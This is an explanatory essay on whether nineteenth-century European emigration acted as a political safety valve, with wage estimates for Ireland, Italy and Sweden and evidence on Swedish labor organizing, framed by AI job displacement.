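# What past labor-surplus emigration suggests about political stability during AI displacement

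## What does it mean to call emigration a safety valve?

From about 1850 to the early 1920s, Europeans who could not find work at home could buy a steamship ticket and look for it in the Americas, where few laws kept newcomers out. Tens of millions did so. Politicians at the time, and historians since, have often called this emigration a safety valve. They argued that letting surplus workers leave relieved economic pressure and so prevented unrest.

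The claim matters again because of AI displacement, the loss of jobs or pay when AI does work that employers used to pay people to do. A farm labourer in Calabria in 1900 could go to New York or Buenos Aires, but a bookkeeper replaced by software in 2026 may find that foreign employers use the same software and that visas are hard to get. If emigration kept Europe calm, mass displacement without such an outlet looks more dangerous than the upheavals of the nineteenth century. If emigration had some other effect, that conclusion doesn't follow, and the opposite could even be true.

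### How many left

Vittorio Daniele, in a chapter of Sinisi's *Emigrazioni e immigrazioni* (2021), counts 41 million overseas departures from eleven European countries between 1851 and 1920. Of these, 15.9 million were from the United Kingdom, which then included Ireland, and 8.6 million from Italy. Gomellini and Ó Gráda write in *Brain Drain and Brain Gain* that more than five million people crossed the Atlantic from Ireland between the Famine of the 1840s and the First World War.

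For a safety valve, the rate of emigration matters more than the total. The usual measure is net emigration, departures minus returns, per thousand residents per year. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2018) quotes the rates below from the 1997 version of Taylor and Williamson's *Convergence in the Age of Mass Migration*. The last column shows how far emigration had shrunk the 1910 population below what it would otherwise have been, compounding each rate r over forty years as 1 − e^(−40r).

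| Country | Net emigrants per 1,000 residents a year, 1870–1910 | Shortfall in population by 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 11.2 | 36% |
| Italy | 9.3 | 31% |
| Norway | 5.3 | 19% |
| Sweden | 4.2 | 15% |
| Old World average | 3.1 | 12% |

The shortfall leaves out the children emigrants would have had at home, so it understates the long-run loss. Gross counts of emigrants make the loss look even larger. About 1.3 million Swedes left between 1860 and 1920, equal to a quarter of the average population over those years. University College Cork's *Historic Emigration* estimates that roughly one in two people born in Ireland in the nineteenth century emigrated.

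The Italian figure is the least certain of the four. Daniele puts departures at nearly 15 million between 1869 and the First World War, but many emigrants went no further than a neighbouring country, and many came back. In their 1994 draft, Taylor and Williamson describe return migration as very high for Italians and close to zero for the Irish and Scandinavians. They put Italy's net rate at only 6.5, after allowing for returns that officials never recorded.

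It is easier to see what drew emigrants abroad. By Daniele's figures, a Chinese cobbler in San Francisco earned 7.25 lire a day in 1880, despite discrimination by employers there, while a cobbler in Naples earned 2.5. The fare from England to the United States fell from about $44 in the 1850s to $20 in the 1880s.

### Four claims in one phrase

Calling emigration a safety valve means claiming that it leaves a place with less unrest than it would have had if the emigrants had stayed. The claim assumes a labor surplus, meaning that more people seek work in the place than employers will hire at a tolerable wage. Enough of those people must leave, and stay away, to shrink the surplus. Their departure must then either raise the wages of those who remain or remove the people most likely to make trouble.

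Any link can break while the others hold. The people who leave may not be the surplus workers. In 1855, one British member of Parliament complained that the country was sending out its "industrious and enterprising" and keeping the drones. Investors may also follow the workers abroad with their money, taking jobs with it. How much this matters depends on capital mobility, or how freely investment moves between countries in search of better returns. Even if wages do rise, better-paid workers may not protest less, since they can also better afford to strike.

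### Who believed it

The idea is older than the great wave. In June 1839 a member of Parliament named Ward told the House of Commons that "Chartism is a knife and fork question", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Chartism was the mass movement for working men's right to vote, and Ward traced the agitation to a "disproportion between our population and the field for the employment of labour". He argued that Parliament could easily suppress violence but could not put the movement down without addressing its source. His remedy was for the government to sell colonial land at a price high enough to stop new arrivals from scattering as smallholders, and to use the revenue to help carry over people who could not afford the passage. The speech contains nearly the whole safety-valve argument, in which surplus labor leads to suffering and suffering to disorder, though Ward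 took the link between hunger and politics as self-evident.

British officials later came to a similar view of Ireland. Keep (1954), in *Official Opinion on Irish Emigration in the late 19th Century*, finds that they almost unanimously favoured Irish emigration between 1851 and 1901 and were even thankful for it. One parliamentary committee defined emigration as "merely the transfer of surplus labour from the Mother Country". Part of the appeal was that it cost the Treasury nothing. Irish emigrants sent home passage money for their relatives, and in 1869 the minister Lord Granville opposed public funding, arguing that it would dry up this private money.

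The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made a similar argument in the early 1880s, that emigration would solve rural pauperism. Biblioteca Liberale describes a debate in Italy in which some people feared losing the most enterprising peasants and artisans, while others welcomed emigration as an outlet that would ease both the labor market and class conflict.

In June 1864 an MP named Hennessy asked the Commons to record its regret that Ireland's farming population was leaving. The government hoped that emigration would bring more livestock and grain and lower spending on poor relief, and Hennessy cited statistics to challenge each of these hopes. Keep suspects that Hennessy's side used emigration partly as a convenient cover for raising other grievances. That may be true, but the statistics were at least an attempt to check whether emigration was bringing the benefits the government hoped for.

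Almost a century later, the Irish themselves stopped calling emigration a safety valve. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 people per thousand left each year, the highest rate in a century, and people began to speak of a haemophiliac country with the blood running out of its veins. The alarm led in 1958 to a national economic plan that no party opposed.

The French economist and statesman Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot raised a different objection before the era of mass migration. In a 1778 letter to the philosopher Richard Price, he predicted that the new American asylum for the oppressed would "oblige the European Governments to be just and enlightened". Ward and the British officials saw emigration as a way to relieve pressure on a government, but Turgot thought it would add pressure, because rulers who treated their subjects badly would lose them.

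### Exit and voice

Most later work on this disagreement uses the vocabulary of the economist Albert Hirschman. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* distinguishes two active responses to a bad situation. A person can leave, which is exit, or stay and try to change things, which is voice. A customer of a failing shop can go elsewhere or complain to the manager, and a citizen of a badly run country can emigrate or join a party or union, or riot. The book suggests that exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who would have complained are gone. Hirschman saw the United States as the great product of exit, built by millions of people who had left their countries instead of staying to fight.

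In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) considered how emigration affected the countries people left. He wrote that the ships carrying emigrants across the Atlantic "contained many actual or potential anarchists and socialists, reformers and revolutionaries". Newcomers also tend to keep quiet for a while in their adopted country, so mass migration may have reduced protest on both sides of the ocean.

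Hirschman also noticed that many of the countries that lost the most people were extending the vote in the same decades, and he suggested that emigration helped make this possible. Once the angriest people had left, rulers could more safely let those who stayed take part in politics. If he was right, exit reduced militant voice and increased peaceful voice through institutions.

Hirschman conjectured that governments may reform because the people they feared have already left, and he looked for earlier discussion of the idea but found none. A government that feels safer can share power at less risk, but it may equally decide that it has no need to. Hirschman acknowledged this, calling it obvious that the emigration of dissenters strengthens an authoritarian regime in the short run. His conjecture differs from Turgot's argument, in which governments reform because they fear losing people.

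Hirschman's 1993 paper *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* describes a case in which exit and voice rose together. The two had mostly been alternatives in East Germany for forty years, but in 1989 mass flight to West Germany combined with growing street demonstrations to bring down the government.

### Three ways departure can matter

Behind these arguments lie three channels, which can all operate at once.

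One mechanism is labor scarcity. When workers leave, those who remain face less competition for jobs and land, and employers have to pay more. Ward's reasoning implies that protest should then fall, since hunger caused it. But scarcity also makes strikers harder to replace, so its effect on strikes is less certain than its effect on bread riots.

Another mechanism is selection. If the most discontented people leave first, protest falls even if wages don't change. The people who stay have the same grievances but fewer organizers. The effect depends on who leaves, and it could be small if the emigrants are mainly young, ambitious people with no particular politics.

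The last of these works through people who never leave. A worker's outside option is the best alternative they would have if they quit or were fired. A better outside option raises their bargaining power, the ability to win concessions because refusing would hurt the other side.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a labourer earns 10 a week and has a one-in-five chance of being dismissed for joining a union. If his only fallback is casual work at 4, joining has an expected cost of 1.2 a week (a fifth of the 6 he would lose). If a brother in Chicago then sends him a prepaid ticket, and his fallback is now worth 9 after allowing for the hardship of moving, the expected cost drops to 0.2. A union that could win each member a raise worth 0.5 a week would not have been worth joining before but is now, even if he never emigrates.

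Swedish employers routinely punished union membership, and Karadja and Prawitz report that historians think the option to emigrate made organizing less risky. In 1934, the historian Hovde argued that a credible threat to leave strengthened European labor in general.

These channels imply different effects on protest. Selection should reduce it, while a better outside option should increase it, or at least its organized forms, such as unions, strikes and votes for the left. Scarcity could do either. The difference matters most when people can no longer emigrate. If emigration worked mainly through selection, unrest should rise because the discontented are stuck at home. If it worked mainly through the outside option, workers lose bargaining power and may become resentful but quiet. These outcomes would be very different for people displaced by AI.

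Emigrants may also spread political ideas by writing home about elections and unions. In *Emigration and Political Development*, the political scientist Moses asks when emigration spreads new political ideas and when it serves as "a venting device" for getting rid of troublemakers. He notes that hardly anyone had studied the question. Karadja and Prawitz looked for American influence in Sweden and found little sign of it.

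### How anyone could tell

Calling emigration a safety valve means claiming that Europe would have had more unrest if the emigrants had stayed. Testing that claim requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without emigration. There is a recognized way to build one for wages. Taylor and Williamson's 1994 draft sets net migration after 1870 to zero in every country, holds technology, capital and prices constant, and calculates what the larger European workforce would have earned. Taylor and Williamson warn that holding everything else constant may exaggerate the effect. There is no comparable method for unrest, because nobody has a reliable formula for how much unrest a larger workforce would cause.

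Comparing places with high and low emigration can mislead. Hirschman cites a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War in which the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. A safety valve would produce that pattern, but so would something else, perhaps the way landowners rented out their land, that both discouraged socialist organizing and pushed people to leave.

Economists try to get around this with an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the cause they are studying. Karadja and Prawitz used the frosts that ruined Swedish harvests between 1864 and 1867 and set off the first large wave of emigration. Because a failed harvest might also change local politics directly, for instance by pushing a parish to spend more on its poor, they controlled separately for frost and for nearness to one of the two main emigration ports.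 They then used only the combination of the two, comparing how many more people a hard frost sent abroad from places near a port than from places far away. If this combination affected later politics only through emigration, then emigration caused the political differences associated with it.

No test can fully prove the assumption that the frosts affected politics only through emigration, but some tests can cast doubt on it. When Karadja and Prawitz repeated their analysis with frosts outside the growing season, which don't damage crops, they found no effect on emigration or politics. With growing-season frosts, they found more labor organizing where more people had left, the opposite of what we should see if emigration worked as a safety valve.

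## How much did emigration raise the wages of those who stayed?

Ward told the Commons that hunger lay behind Chartism, but his remedy, emigration, would work only if it made workers scarce at home and employers responded by paying more. This seems to have happened in Ireland after the Famine. Boyer, Hatton and O'Rourke (1994), in *The Impact of Emigration on Real Wages in Ireland, 1850-1914*, find that the real farm wage doubled between 1860 and 1913, while the country was losing people and industrializing slowly. But wages were rising in most of Europe. In the data that Taylor and Williamson assembled for their 1994 draft, German real wages rose by half between 1870 and 1910, although departures from Germany barely exceeded arrivals. Some of the Irish rise would presumably have come without emigration.

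### From emigrants to wages

Taylor and Williamson estimate emigration's share of the rise with one formula, which they apply to seventeen countries:

change in wages = change in labor supply ÷ elasticity of labor demand

The elasticity of labor demand is the percentage by which employers cut the number of workers they want when wages rise by 1%, or increase it when wages fall by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, employers will want 10% more workers when wages fall by 5%.

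Taylor and Williamson estimate the change in labor supply by adjusting net emigration three times. They subtract a tenth for emigrants who returned without being recorded. They multiply by 1.65 because emigrants were mostly young adults, and so more likely to work than the people who stayed. Then they multiply by 0.8, assuming that an emigrant produced four-fifths as much as the average worker. They admit they have little evidence for this last number, which they chose because immigrants to the United States usually started in the lowest-level jobs.

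The elasticity of labor demand comes from two more numbers:

elasticity of labor demand = σ ÷ (1 − θ)

Here θ is labor's share of national income, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can use workers in place of land and machinery. When substitution is easy, employers can absorb extra workers without cutting pay much. A high labor share also limits the pay cut, because land and capital then matter less to output, so spreading them across more workers does less harm. Taylor and Williamson estimate σ at 0.62 from decade averages for fourteen countries between 1870 and 1913.

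The Irish case takes six lines.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net emigration, 1870–1910 | Average of four decades | 11.24 per 1,000 a year |
| After unrecorded returns | 11.24 × 0.9 | 10.12 per 1,000 |
| As a loss of labor | 10.12 × 1.65 × 0.8 | 13.35 per 1,000 |
| Loss of labor over forty years | 1 − e^(−40 × 0.01335) | 41% |
| Elasticity of labor demand | 0.62 ÷ (1 − 0.53) | 1.32 |
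| Fall in wages if nobody had left | 41% ÷ 1.32 | 31% |

On Taylor and Williamson's index, where 100 is the British real wage in 1905, Irish wages rose from 49 in 1870 to 91 in 1910. Without emigration they would have reached only 63, so emigration accounts for two-thirds of the rise. The formula behind the 63 is accurate only for small changes, and the change here is 41%. Compounding the same elasticity over the whole change puts the wage 33% lower without emigration, close to the 31% implied by these figures.

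The same method implies that, without emigration, wages would have been 23% lower in Italy and 10% lower in Sweden. Sweden lost 18% of its labor force, but Taylor and Williamson put labor's share of income there at 65%, against 53% in Ireland, so losing the same percentage of workers raised wages less in Sweden. A 1985 study by the economist Karlström used a different method and found that emigration had raised Swedish wages by 9% by 1890.

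The Irish result rests on thin evidence. The estimate of σ comes from fourteen countries that did not include Ireland, and the labor share is for the whole United Kingdom, which was far more industrial. Taylor and Williamson also got three different values for σ from three ways of estimating it: 0.22, 0.62 and 0.87. The highest value reduces the Irish effect to 22%, while the lowest raises it to 88%, which is not credible. The effect also depends on how productive the emigrants were. If the member of Parliament who complained about losing the industrious and keeping the drones was right, and each emigrant was worth 1.2 average workers instead of 0.8, the Irish effect would be about 42%.

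Taylor and Williamson revised their estimates before publishing the paper in 1997. A blog post, Croaking Cassandra's *Immigration, convergence and history* (2015), quotes the later set, in which emigration raised wages by 32% in Ireland, 28% in Italy, 10% in Norway and 7.5% in Sweden. These percentages are measured from the lower wage, without emigration, while the earlier ones are measured from the higher wage, with it. The Irish estimate therefore changed by more than it appears to, because a 32% rise from the lower wage is a 24% fall from the higher one. The table puts both sets on the same base.

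| Country | Labor force lost, 1994 draft | Wages without emigration, 1994 draft | Labor force lost, 1997 | Wages without emigration, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 41% | −31% | 45% | −24% |
| Italy | 29% | −23% | 39% | −22% |
| Norway | 22% | −12% | 24% | −9% |
| Sweden | 18% | −10% | 20% | −7% |

The later set shows larger losses of labor but smaller effects on wages. For Ireland, Norway and Sweden, the formula gives the larger losses if the 10% deduction for unrecorded returns is left out. Italy's loss grew further because the 1997 version also starts from a higher rate of net emigration, 9.3 per 1,000 a year instead of 7.2. Wages respond less to each lost worker in the later set, and the new Irish figure is almost exactly what σ = 0.87 would produce. A change in that one uncertain number therefore seems to have reduced the Irish result by about a quarter. The ranking of countries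 stayed the same, and the effects were still large in Ireland and Italy and modest in Scandinavia.

### When capital can move

All of these estimates hold the stock of capital constant, which Taylor and Williamson's own results give reason to doubt. Real wages in their seventeen countries drew closer together between 1870 and 1910. By their calculation, migration alone would have narrowed the gaps by 168% of the actual amount, so some other force must have been pushing wages apart. They think it was mainly capital, which European investors were sending to the Americas and Australia, some of it following the emigrants and some going after land and minerals. They tentatively guess that these flows may have offset as much as two-thirds of the effect of migration. Williamson (1998), in *The Economics of Mass Migration*, later credits migration with about 70% of the narrowing.

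To estimate how emigration affected Irish wages, Boyer and colleagues built a model of the Irish economy in 1907–8 with farming, manufacturing and services sectors. In the model, workers can move between town and country, and Ireland trades at world prices. The researchers then added back the population lost to emigration and recalculated wages, rents and output.

The effect of emigration on wages depends on how many more workers Ireland would have had without it. Projecting the 1851 population forward with no emigration gives 9.8 million people in 1911, more than twice the actual number. But Irish counties that had lost more emigrants had higher birth rates within marriage, which suggests that families partly replaced the people who left. If births made up for half of the departures, the 1911 population without emigration would have been 6.5 million, about the same as in 1851. The labor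 force would therefore have been between 49% and 123% larger than it actually was.

In one version of the model, the capital stock stays at its actual 1907–8 level. In the other, investors can put as much money into Ireland as they like at the world rate of interest.

| Change if nobody had emigrated | Capital fixed | Capital mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Farm wage | −16% to −29% | −6% to −11% |
| Other wages | −19% to −34% | −6% to −11% |
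| Income per head | −13% to −25% | −5% to −9% |
| Land rent | +50% to +120% | +39% to +96% |
| Return on capital | +38% to +83% | +2% to +3% |

The last row explains the rest of the table. A country with more workers and the same number of workshops, ploughs and railway wagons gives each worker less to work with, so each produces and earns less. Workshop owners earn much more, because labor is cheap and equipment is scarce. If money cannot cross borders, wages stay low and returns stay high. If it can, a return 38% above the old one attracts investors, who keep building until the return falls to what they could earn elsewhere. By then each worker has roughly as much equipment as when the workforce was smaller. Only land is still scarce, which lowers wages by a few percent.

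Emigration therefore also deprived Ireland of the workshops that would have employed the emigrants. In the upper scenario, manufacturing employment in 1908 without emigration is 130% above its actual level if capital is mobile, but only 30% above it if capital is fixed.

The assumption that capital was mobile seems to fit Ireland better, because Ireland shared a government and a financial system with the world's largest exporter of capital. Taylor and Williamson think the capital market of 1900 was probably as integrated as that of the 1990s. Cutting their original 31% by two-thirds, in line with their guess about capital flows, gives about 10%, which is within the range that Boyer and colleagues find with mobile capital. But capital was probably not perfectly mobile. Investors did not rush to employ Ireland's plentiful cheap labor in 1851, and capital did not always follow emigrants, since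 Sweden imported capital during the same decades in which it lost people. An effect of 10% to 20% on Irish wages seems more defensible than the 31% in the draft.

Boyer and colleagues also report a much larger estimate. They compared the Irish farm wage, measured against the price of farm produce, with the size of the male population in each year from 1867 to 1913. A 1% fall in the population went with a 3.2% rise in the wage. In their model, with capital fixed, the same fall raises the farm wage by only about a third of 1%, which is easier to believe. Taken literally, the larger estimate means that 49% more people would have cut farm pay by about 70%. Boyer and colleagues call that estimate surprisingly large and point out that the farm workforce shrank faster than the population, so the comparison overstates the effect of each departure.

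Even by the cautious estimates, emigration explains a sizeable part of Ireland's wage gains relative to Britain. Between 1858 and 1908 the Irish farm wage gained 14 percentage points on the British one. Without emigration, the gain would have been 6 to 10 points if capital was mobile and at most 2 points if it was fixed. With fixed capital and the upper estimate of emigration's effect, Ireland would have fallen further behind.

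### Who paid for the higher wages

Emigration raised Irish wages more than it raised Irish income per head. Taylor and Williamson estimate in their draft that without emigration, wages in Ireland would have been 31% lower, but income per head only 10% lower. For Sweden the figures are 10% and 2%.

Emigration raised income per head less than wages because emigrants were more likely to be workers than the population as a whole, about 90% compared with about 60%. Their departure left more land and capital per remaining worker, but also more children and old people per worker. Emigration reduced Ireland's population by about 33% and, by the formula, its output by about 23%, so income per head rose. If the emigrants had been somewhat more productive than Taylor and Williamson assume, or if even more of them had been of working age, income per head would have risen less and might have fallen.

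Boyer and colleagues find a smaller gap between the effects on wages and on income per head. In their model, with capital fixed, income per head falls by 13% to 25% if the emigrants stay, nearly as much as wages. They add back the same percentage of workers as of people, reasoning that over sixty years the emigrants would have had children and grown old at home. The right treatment depends on the period, because the age effect is strong for a decade or two after a wave of departures and fades over several generations.

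In both studies, emigration moved income from the owners of land and capital to workers. Landowners lost most. Boyer and colleagues estimate that Irish land rents in 1908 would have been between 39% and 120% higher without emigration, because more people would have been competing for the same fields. Landowners lose whether or not capital can move, because land is the one thing in the model that nobody can import. Investors lose a great deal if their money has to stay in Ireland and almost nothing if they can take it elsewhere.

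Williamson compares the unskilled wage with the value of an acre of farmland. Between 1870 and the First World War, this ratio rose 2.7-fold in Britain, by even more in Ireland, and 2.3-fold in Sweden and Denmark. In Australia it fell to a quarter of its 1870 level. Besides emigration, cheap grain from the Americas raised the ratio in Europe by pushing down land values. The ratio rose less in countries with tariffs, 1.8-fold in France and 1.4-fold in Germany, and did not rise at all in Spain.

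Ward wanted emigration to act as a safety valve by relieving hunger, and higher pay for labourers would do that. Emigration also narrowed the gap between labourers and landowners without redistributive taxes, an effect Ward did not discuss. Williamson finds that inequality fell in Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Italy and rose in the countries that received the emigrants. If people riot because they are hungry, the rise in wages matters most, but if they riot because others are rich while they are poor, the fall in rents may have mattered as much.

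### Which workers gained

Workers compete mainly with people who do similar jobs, so a national average hides differences in how emigration affected wages. Boyer and colleagues find that the pay of Irish carpenters and fitters stayed at about 90% of British wages from 1870 to 1913. Between 1860 and 1913, unskilled building workers went from 58% of the British wage to 72%, and farm labourers from 61% to 75%. Skilled workers were already moving around the United Kingdom as a single labour market. The surplus in Ireland was among unskilled workers, and Williamson describes the emigrants of the period as mostly and increasingly unskilled, so wages caught up in the jobs where emigration had reduced competition.

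The European Union's 2004 enlargement allows a check with better data, because it let Poles and Lithuanians work in Britain and Ireland without a visa. Dustmann, Frattini and Rosso (2015), in *The Effect of Emigration from Poland on Polish Wages*, used household surveys from 1998 to 2007 that asked about family members living abroad. Workers with intermediate skills were the most likely to leave, and that group's wages rose the most. The average effect was small. The least skilled workers gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because labourers have less work when the electricians they work alongside emigrate.

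Elsner (2013), in *Emigration and Wages*, found the same pattern across age groups in Lithuania, where most of the emigrants were young. Over five years, emigration raised the wages of young workers by about 6% but did not raise those of older workers. He calculated these effects from a model of labor demand fitted to survey and census data, so they share some of the weaknesses of Taylor and Williamson's estimates, but the emigration was recent and much better recorded.

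The modern gains are smaller than the historical ones mainly because a smaller share of the workforce left. They support the basic mechanism behind the nineteenth-century estimates, although wages need not rise for everyone who stays. Emigration raises the pay of workers who could have taken the emigrants' jobs, but it may lower the pay of those who worked with them. It therefore helps discontented people only if they emigrate themselves or compete for work with those who do.

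### A hundred years later

Taylor and Williamson's calculation stops in 1910. *Emigration and Long-Run Economic Development* (Fontana, Manacorda and colleagues, 2025) follows Italian municipalities to 2001 and finds that those that sent the most people abroad ended up smaller, poorer and less educated.

Fontana and colleagues counted emigrants from 5,803 municipalities between 1884 and 1920 and divided by the 1881 population. Because people may have left towns that were already in decline, or towns prosperous enough for families to afford the fare, the researchers used an instrumental variable, as Karadja and Prawitz did with the Swedish frosts. In 1884–85 the Italian government had asked mayors and prefects whether emigration agents, pamphlets or similar promotion had reached their area. The instrument was each municipality's distance from the nearest one that reported such activity. News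 of jobs abroad spread from neighbour to neighbour, and every ten kilometres of distance meant about 4 fewer emigrants per 100 residents over the period.

They then compared a municipality at the 75th percentile of emigration rates with one at the 25th, a difference of 59 emigrants per 100 residents of 1881. In 2001 the high-emigration municipality had 54% fewer people than it would have had at the lower rate, and income per head was 13.6% lower. The share of residents who had finished high school was 4.3 percentage points (about 16%) lower.

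Towns close to the agents may have differed from other towns in other ways. Agents might have preferred places near railways or ports, for example. Fontana and colleagues control for distance to railways, ports and provincial capitals, as well as terrain, weather, earthquakes and population in 1881. They also find no relation between later emigration and population in 1871, before the great departures began. The results hold in the North and in the Center-South separately, and dropping any one region changes little. These checks don't prove that distance from the agents mattered only through emigration, but they make other explanations less likely.

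The decline built up slowly. Between 1901 and 1921 high-emigration municipalities had only 9% to 15% fewer people, partly because 30% to 50% of Italian emigrants eventually returned. The gap widened in every later generation. From the 1950s these places had fewer children, and from the 1930s a smaller share of their workers were in services, the sector that later drove Italian growth. They had fewer manufacturing firms from 1927, the first year with data. Schooling fell behind gradually, with the clearest gap in 2001. Fontana and colleagues take this to mean that people had less reason to stay in school where few jobs required it. Losing the best-educated emigrants seems to have mattered less, since literacy in 1911 and 1921 was only slightly lower, and the difference could be due to chance.

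The early figures also raise a doubt about the size of the Italian wage gains. The average municipality sent about 62 emigrants per 100 residents, close to the gap between the high and low places in the comparison. If that much emigration cut the population by only 9% to 15%, Taylor and Williamson's figure for Italy's lost labor is probably too high. Using 9% to 15% in their formula gives a wage gain of about 10% to 17%, compared with 23% in their draft. The calculation is rough because differences between towns need not add up to a national total, but like the Irish evidence on capital, it suggests a smaller gain.

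Fontana and colleagues also checked whether Italian farms adapted to having fewer workers. In the 1929 agricultural census, they found no effect of emigration on yields, farm size or the number of horses, then the main farm equipment. Small farmers could rarely borrow, and large landowners relied on cheap seasonal labor. Scarce labor can push employers towards machinery, as research on the American immigration quotas of the 1920s suggests, but only if they have the money and a reason to buy it.

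Emigration did not leave every region worse off. Fontana and colleagues contrast Italy with Galicia in north-western Spain, where Fernández Sánchez (2022) studied the departures of 1900 to 1930. Galicia also lost many educated people at first, but it made up the loss within a decade of the end of the wave, and high-emigration municipalities later became better educated than the rest. Emigrants had paid for schools in their home towns, and those who returned brought back a higher regard for education. In Sweden, Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz (2022) found that emigration encouraged innovation.

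Fontana and colleagues could not test whether Italian emigrants sent back less, because they had no data on migrant-funded schools or return migration by municipality. Returning emigrants alone are unlikely to explain Galicia's success, since Italy also had high rates of return. How the money was spent may have mattered more, because a school was a lasting addition to the town, while food or another ticket was not.

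### How wages could rise while places declined

Higher wages in 1910 and lower incomes in 2001 are compatible, partly because they describe different things. Taylor and Williamson estimate the effect on the average Italian worker, while Fontana and colleagues compare Italian towns with one another. When a family moved from a Calabrian village to Turin in the 1960s, the village lost income and Turin gained it, which widened the gap between towns without making Italy poorer. Some of the 13.6% could therefore be income that emigration moved within the country. The comparison also leaves out the emigrants and their descendants, many of whom did better in New York or Buenos Aires than they would have at home.

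A more basic reason is that Boyer and colleagues, like Taylor and Williamson, assume constant returns to scale. This means that an economy with half the workers, land and capital produces exactly half as much, so a town's size has no effect on its productivity. In these models, emigration can raise wages a lot if capital stays, or a little if capital leaves, but it can never lower them. They therefore could not have produced the Italian decline, whatever numbers went into them.

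Fontana and colleagues explain the decline by dropping that assumption. In a larger town, employers find suitable workers more easily, people learn from each other, and there are enough customers to support a doctor, a bank or a machine shop. Each departure therefore raises the income of those who stay by leaving more land for each of them, but lowers it by making the town smaller. In a crowded farming village in 1900, where income came from a fixed amount of land, the gain from extra land should have been larger than the loss from a smaller town. By 1970 most Italian income came from factories and services, which depend much more on the size of the town. The early gain would have shrunk as farming did, while the disadvantage of being small kept growing.

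The Italian figures give a rough idea of the second effect's strength. A population 54% smaller went with an income 13.6% lower, so each 10% fall in population went with a fall of about 2% in income per head. Part of that fall came through weaker schooling and the shortage of industry, so population size alone doesn't explain it. The fall is still small compared with the wage gains of the mass migration era. A village would have had to lose a large part of its population before the damage cancelled a 10% rise in wages, though the Italian villages eventually did.

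The benefits of emigration came well before the harms, which matters for political stability. A government that feared unrest in 1900 got relief within a few years, as surplus workers left and pay began to rise. Two or three generations later, different governments had to deal with towns that had few young people and little industry. Some of those towns may have become a political problem, since voters in shrinking places sometimes turn against the parties in power.

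## Did emigration quiet or strengthen the labor movement in Scandinavia?

Emigration probably raised wages in Scandinavia by a tenth or less, less than in Ireland or Italy. Its political effects are easier to trace there, because Swedish clergy, shipping companies and popular movements left records for almost every municipality. Karadja and Prawitz (2019, *Journal of Political Economy*) used these records and found that labor organizing was stronger where more people had left. Pettersson-Lidbom (2020) argued that their study contains several errors and that correcting any one of them eliminates the relationship.

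### Ljusne or America

The Swedish Social Democratic Party dates from 1889 and the national union confederation from 1898. The party and the unions worked so closely that Karadja and Prawitz count their members together as one labor movement, which grew from 2,308 people in 1890 to 75,724 in 1900. It wanted the right to organize, an eight-hour day and votes for everyone. Joining was risky because employers fired, evicted and blacklisted members. Until 1885, strikers also faced forced labor under a law against loitering.

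Karadja and Prawitz describe a conflict in Ljusne, a company town where Count Walther von Hallwyl, a member of the upper house of parliament, owned every building and allowed no political or union organizing. In 1906 the local Social Democratic club clashed with the company and sent an incendiary telegram to the king. The company fired the leaders, and the police told others to stop or face eviction. More than a hundred workers emigrated instead. One fired organizer said that for people like him there were only two places in the world, Ljusne or America. Newspapers across Sweden reported the exodus, which badly damaged the count's reputation. When the plant closed the next year, the company announced pensions for its older workers.

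Ljusne lost many of its most defiant workers to emigration, as we would expect if emigration acted as a safety valve. But they could risk defiance partly because people from the town had been moving to America since the 1860s, which gave them somewhere to go. We can't tell from one town whether emigration did more to quiet or to strengthen the labor movement across Sweden.

### From frost to emigration

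Karadja and Prawitz used frost combined with nearness to a port as their instrument for emigration. They counted a month as a frost shock if its number of days below freezing was more than one standard deviation above that month's long-run average. They added up the shocks in each municipality's growing seasons from 1864 to 1867, and the typical municipality had three. May 1867 was the coldest May in Swedish records.

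More than 95% of Swedish emigrants sailed from Gothenburg or Malmö, while Stockholm, by far the largest city, handled about 2%. An invented example, in people per 1,000 residents, shows how to compare places near these two ports with places far away.

| | Mild frost | Hard frost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emigrants, near a port | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| Emigrants, far from a port | 80 | 100 | 20 |
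| Union members, near a port | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Union members, far from a port | 9 | 12 | 3 |

Hard frost led 60 extra people to emigrate from places near a port and 20 from places far away, so being near a port accounts for 40 of the 60. The same subtraction for union membership gives 4 extra members, or one for every ten extra emigrants. The subtraction also removes any direct effect of frost on politics, provided that effect was the same in both kinds of place.

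A rise of one standard deviation in the combined measure of frost and nearness raised emigration between 1867 and 1920 by 14%. A few cold springs could have such a lasting effect because the first emigrants wrote home about jobs and sent tickets to relatives. Around half of Swedish emigrants in the early 1880s travelled on prepaid tickets. Where frost had raised emigration by 10% in the first wave, up to 1879, emigration was also about 10% higher in later decades. Frosts after 1880 had no such effect.

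The weak point is the assumption that frost did equal harm near the ports and far from them. Farmers near Gothenburg may have had better markets and so suffered less from a lost harvest. Karadja and Prawitz therefore controlled for the interaction between frost and nearness to other trading ports and to towns, which barely changed the estimates. They also found that their measure was unrelated to population growth before 1865 or to earlier infant, child and maternal deaths, though it was associated with somewhat smaller populations. When they substituted frosts from other four-year periods, the estimated effects were scattered around zero, and those for 1864–67 were at the extremes.

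### Unions, strikes and votes

The table gives the main results for roughly 2,200 to 2,400 municipalities. Most of the estimates come from *Emigrationen till Amerika och den svenska arbetarrörelsen* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2018), a Swedish-language summary. The last column is calculated from these estimates.

| Outcome | Average municipality | With 10% more emigrants | With twice as many emigrants |
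|---|---|---|---|
| Residents in the labor movement, 1900–20 | 1% | +0.23 points | +1.6 points |
| Residents on strike in 1909 | 1% | +0.32 points | +2.2 points |
| Left's share of the vote, 1911–21 | 25% | +1.2 points | +8.3 points |
| Turnout, 1911–21 | 60% | +0.8 points | about +5.5 points |
| Poor relief per resident, 1919 | 2.76 kronor | +0.11 kronor | +0.77 kronor |
| Left's share of the vote, 1998–2014 | 36% | +0.8 points | +5.7 points |

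Karadja and Prawitz's equations imply that doubling emigration raised membership by 1.6 percentage points and 1919 welfare spending by 28%. They report 2.3 points and 40% for a doubling, but they use the natural logarithm of emigration, so those figures are for an increase of one logarithmic unit, which is a 2.7-fold rise. The figures for a 10% increase are close to exact.

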